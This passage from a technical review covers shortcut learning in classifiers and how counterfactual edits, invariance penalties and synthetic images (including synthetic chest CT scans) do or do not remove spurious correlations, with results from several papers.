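Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points but lowered accuracy on changed negations by 14. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because replacing a phrase can change the meaning in many ways. When edited examples made up only a tenth of the 7,000 training examples, the losses mostly disappeared, but the gains also shrank. Training on the ordinary examples apparently kept RoBERTa using the features that the edits did not cover.

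In Joshi and He's experiments, varying the edits helped more than adding examples. With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more kinds of edit. When they added more edits of the existing kinds, training on them beat training on ordinary pairs only up to about 2,000 examples. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tried to increase variety by letting a language model make larger than minimal changes to film reviews. Training on these texts improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

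The crowdworkers' edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. In SNLI, a hypothesis that contains "no" or "not" usually contradicts its premise. This was true even more often in the edited pairs, perhaps because inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. Joshi and He tested classifiers on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contained such a word but did not contradict the premise. Classifiers trained on the edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for those trained on ordinary pairs.

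### When it helps to ignore a feature

These edits change the label and leave the suspected shortcut alone. Developers can also do the reverse, changing the shortcut and training the classifier to give the same output for both versions. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

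for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z. They show that the benefit of this invariance in new data depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

Suppose the label is the number of stars a reviewer gives a film, and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so Veitch and colleagues treat the label as a cause of the input. If the label is instead the number of readers who find a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment, the text influences the readers' votes, so the input is a cause of the label.

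Without pairs of texts that differ only in Z, developers can check only a statistical consequence of invariance, which differs between the two cases. For film ratings, the classifier's output must be independent of genre among films with the same rating. Suppose 80% of romances and 20% of horror films get good ratings. A perfect classifier would predict good ratings at those same rates, so forcing it to predict them equally often for both genres would make it less accurate.

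Suppose a classifier predicts helpful votes, and books receive both warmer reviews and more votes than clothing, however well the reviews are written. The classifier's output must then be independent of sentiment across all reviews, but it need not be among reviews with similar numbers of votes. A clothing review with many votes probably had to be better written than a book review with as many. Even a classifier that judged only the writing would therefore give different outputs for warm and cold reviews with similar numbers of votes.

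Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In the training data for predicting helpful votes, sentiment and label matched in 30% of the reviews. Without a penalty, BERT's accuracy fell below chance on a test set where they matched in 80%. The penalty that suited the causal structure made accuracy more stable but lowered it somewhat on data like the training set. When the task was to predict a product's category, which is a cause of the text, the wrong penalty, which required independence across all reviews, made BERT more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

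They also consider new data in which only the non-causal link between the label and Z has changed and each label is as common as before. If the label causes the input, they prove that the invariant classifier that is most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate invariant one on the new data. If the input causes the label, the proof needs further assumptions. For example, readers might vote for long reviews of books but short reviews of shoes. A change in the share of book reviews would then change the relation between length and votes, and invariance to sentiment wouldn't prevent the resulting errors.

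Invariance can also discard useful information. Enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A classifier that ignores everything sentiment affects must also ignore this detail, even though using it would improve predictions in every setting.

Veitch and colleagues' penalties can't replace constructed inputs when features always occur together. If every romance has a good rating and every horror film a bad one, there are no films of different genres with the same rating to compare. Requiring the output to be independent of genre across all the films wouldn't help either, because the output would then also be independent of the rating. Constructed pairs can still enforce invariance to genre directly, provided the edits change nothing else.

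### An artifact learned in training

In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021), Chang, Adam and Goldenberg tried both kinds of edit on photographs from the nine classes that Xiao and colleagues used. In some images they kept the object and its label but scrambled the background pixels. In others they removed the object, filled the hole with an inpainting network and trained the classifier not to give the original label.

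The test images showed objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class or a different one. After ordinary training, the classifiers' accuracy was 71.0% with matching backgrounds and 47.5% with mismatched ones, a gap of 23.5 points. After training with both kinds of edit, it was 71.5% and 54.2%, a gap of 17.3 points. The edits therefore reduced this measure of background dependence by only about a quarter.

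When Chang and colleagues removed objects and filled the holes with repeated pieces of the background, the classifier's accuracy on pasted objects with matching backgrounds fell from 71.0% to 58.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 82%. Xiao and colleagues had filled holes in a similar way to make the backgrounds of the test images. The classifier had probably learned to treat the repeated pattern as a sign that the object was missing.

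### Synthetic origin as a shortcut

Synthetic images with the right labels and realistic backgrounds can still create this problem if the classifier can tell them from real ones. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, illustrate this with land birds and water birds. Suppose a dataset contains 100 real photographs of each, and 95 of each show the bird against its matching background. To balance the dataset, a developer adds 90 synthetic images to each of the two rare groups, land birds on water and water birds on land.

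| Background | Real land birds | Real water birds | Synthetic land birds | Synthetic water birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 95 | 5 | 0 | 90 |
| Water | 5 | 95 | 90 | 0 |

Each background now has 95 birds of each kind, so the background alone no longer predicts the label. But every synthetic bird on water is a land bird, compared with 5% of the real birds on water. A classifier could therefore ignore the birds, following the background in real photographs and giving the opposite answer in synthetic ones. It would be right for 190 of the 200 real birds and all 180 synthetic ones, or 97.4% of the training images. On real photographs with birds and backgrounds evenly mixed, it would be right only half the time.

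Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding more synthetic images can't remove this correlation. Suppose that, among the real images, background b is more common than background b′ in class y, while b′ is more common than b in class y′. Let B be the background, G the origin (real or synthetic) and Y the label. Then, whatever synthetic images the developer adds,

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y).

The proof needs only the real images. Let M and N be the numbers of real images of class y on backgrounds b and b′, and let M′ and N′ be the corresponding numbers for class y′. If the label were independent of background and origin together, the two classes would occur in the same ratio on both backgrounds among the real images. That would require

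M · N′ = N · M′.

But M is larger than N, and N′ is larger than M′, so the left side must be larger than the right. For the birds, the left side is 95 × 95 = 9,025 and the right side is 5 × 5 = 25. Synthetic images don't change any of these four numbers. The developer could balance them by discarding 90 real photographs from each common group, but only 20 would remain in total.

The theorem describes the data, but a classifier does not necessarily learn every correlation in it. The classifier may be unable to detect the synthetic images, or the birds may be easier to recognise than the traces of the generator. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether it learns the shortcut. A teacher who rejects bad edits, as in the experiments with smiling faces, can keep wrong labels out of the training data but may not notice a trace that all the edits share.

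### Synthetic images first, real images second

Qraitem and colleagues propose training the classifier in two stages, first on a balanced set of synthetic images and then on the real ones. All the images within a stage have the same origin, so origin can't help to predict the label. But the real images are still confounded, and the classifier may learn the old shortcut in the second stage.

Stable Diffusion generated the synthetic images from prompts that named both the class and the background. One of the datasets contains small dogs, big dogs, land birds and water birds, with 95% to 99.9% of each class on its usual background. The table gives accuracy on real test images, averaged over these levels of confounding.

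| Training | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 | 68.1 |
| Balanced synthetic images only | 51.2 | 77.0 |
| Real images, with synthetic ones added to the rare groups | 59.5 | 75.6 |
| Real images mixed with a balanced synthetic set | 48.9 | 76.8 |
| Real images, then synthetic | 59.6 | 82.8 |
| Synthetic images, then real | 72.6 | 83.4 |

Training on synthetic images and then real ones gave the best result, 13 points above the better of the two mixtures for the worst group. Keeping the sources apart isn't enough to explain this, because training in the opposite order also keeps them apart but did worse (fifth row). Ending with real images probably helps the classifier adjust to the kind of image in the test.

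Some evidence suggests that the mixtures taught the classifiers to use whether an image was real or synthetic. After training with synthetic images in the rare groups, the classifier's accuracy on synthetic test images averaged 82.5% but was 68.7% for the worst group. A classifier that had learned to predict the class rarely seen with a given background when the image was synthetic would show such a difference. In maps of the networks' internal values, real and synthetic images also formed separate clusters after mixed training but were closer together after two-stage training. The maps show that the networks represented the two sources differently, but not that this caused their errors.

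Balancing the synthetic images accounts for only part of the gain. On photographs of faces in which smiling was confounded with gender, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images. Two-stage training raised it to 69.6% when the synthetic faces had the same confounding as the real ones, and to 82.3% when they were balanced. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from additional training on synthetic faces that still contained the shortcut.

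The developers also had to know the shortcut to name it in the prompt. When they left gender out, accuracy for the worst group was 77.6%, probably because Stable Diffusion did not produce equal numbers of men and women. They also chose the learning rate using a validation set with at least ten images from every group, but in completely confounded data some groups have no images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

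Researchers have continued to use diffusion models for balancing, as in *DDB* ("Diffusion Driven Balancing", 2025). *BiasEdit* (2026) automates the choice of what to edit. It uses statistics about the images and the words that describe them to find suspicious attributes, then changes those attributes with a text-guided image editor. The paper reports large improvements on benchmark datasets, even when every training image fits the shortcut, and better results than existing methods for removing bias.

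When the features are completely confounded, the existing models that describe and edit the images have to separate them. Scimeca and colleagues tried to do this without such models, using a generator trained only on the confounded data, and most of their networks kept following the shortcut. Complete confounding also makes an image's origin, real or edited, more useful as a shortcut. If every real cow stands on grass, every real camel on sand, and every edited image shows the reverse, a classifier can get every training image right by combining background and origin.

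To find out how much accuracy a classifier loses by training on constructed images, an experimenter would also train one on real images in which the features are balanced. Qraitem and colleagues did not make this comparison. One method they tested uses a small balanced set of real images, but only to adjust the network's last layer.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) ran a limited test of whether training on constructed inputs removes a shortcut in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest CT scans. Some combinations of age and sex were rare in the training data, so the experiment concerns unequal representation more than a known shortcut. They generated 40,000 images with a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, with equal numbers for every combination of age group, sex and diagnosis.

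The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. The table gives its average over the groups and its value for the worst group.

| Training data | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Subset of those images with balanced classes | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| 500 real images mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.696 | 0.157 |
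| 40,000 synthetic images, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |
| 40,000 real images mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.852 | 0.31 |

The third and fourth rows use nearly the same images, so the order of training made a large difference. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the mixture had too few real images to correct the generator's errors, since synthetic images outnumbered real ones by 80 to 1. They don't attribute the difference to a shortcut based on origin. The last row supports their explanation, because mixing worked much better with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. The balanced mixture gave the highest average in the table, though the two-stage classifier still did better on the worst group.

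The second row is the comparison with balanced real data, but the paper's list of experiments describes the subset only as "class-balanced". That would mean equal numbers of healthy and infected patients, not equal numbers in each age and sex group. A classifier trained on real scans balanced by age and sex might do better.

Ibrahim and colleagues also claim that their method needs about 100 times less real data, because 585 real images were enough to beat training on all 58,499. That comparison leaves out the 62,829 real images, with diagnoses, that they used to train the generator. Counting them, the method used 63,414 real images, more than the classifier it beat. The saving would apply to a hospital that received the finished generator, but they tested the method on only one dataset, so they don't show whether the generator would work on another hospital's scans.
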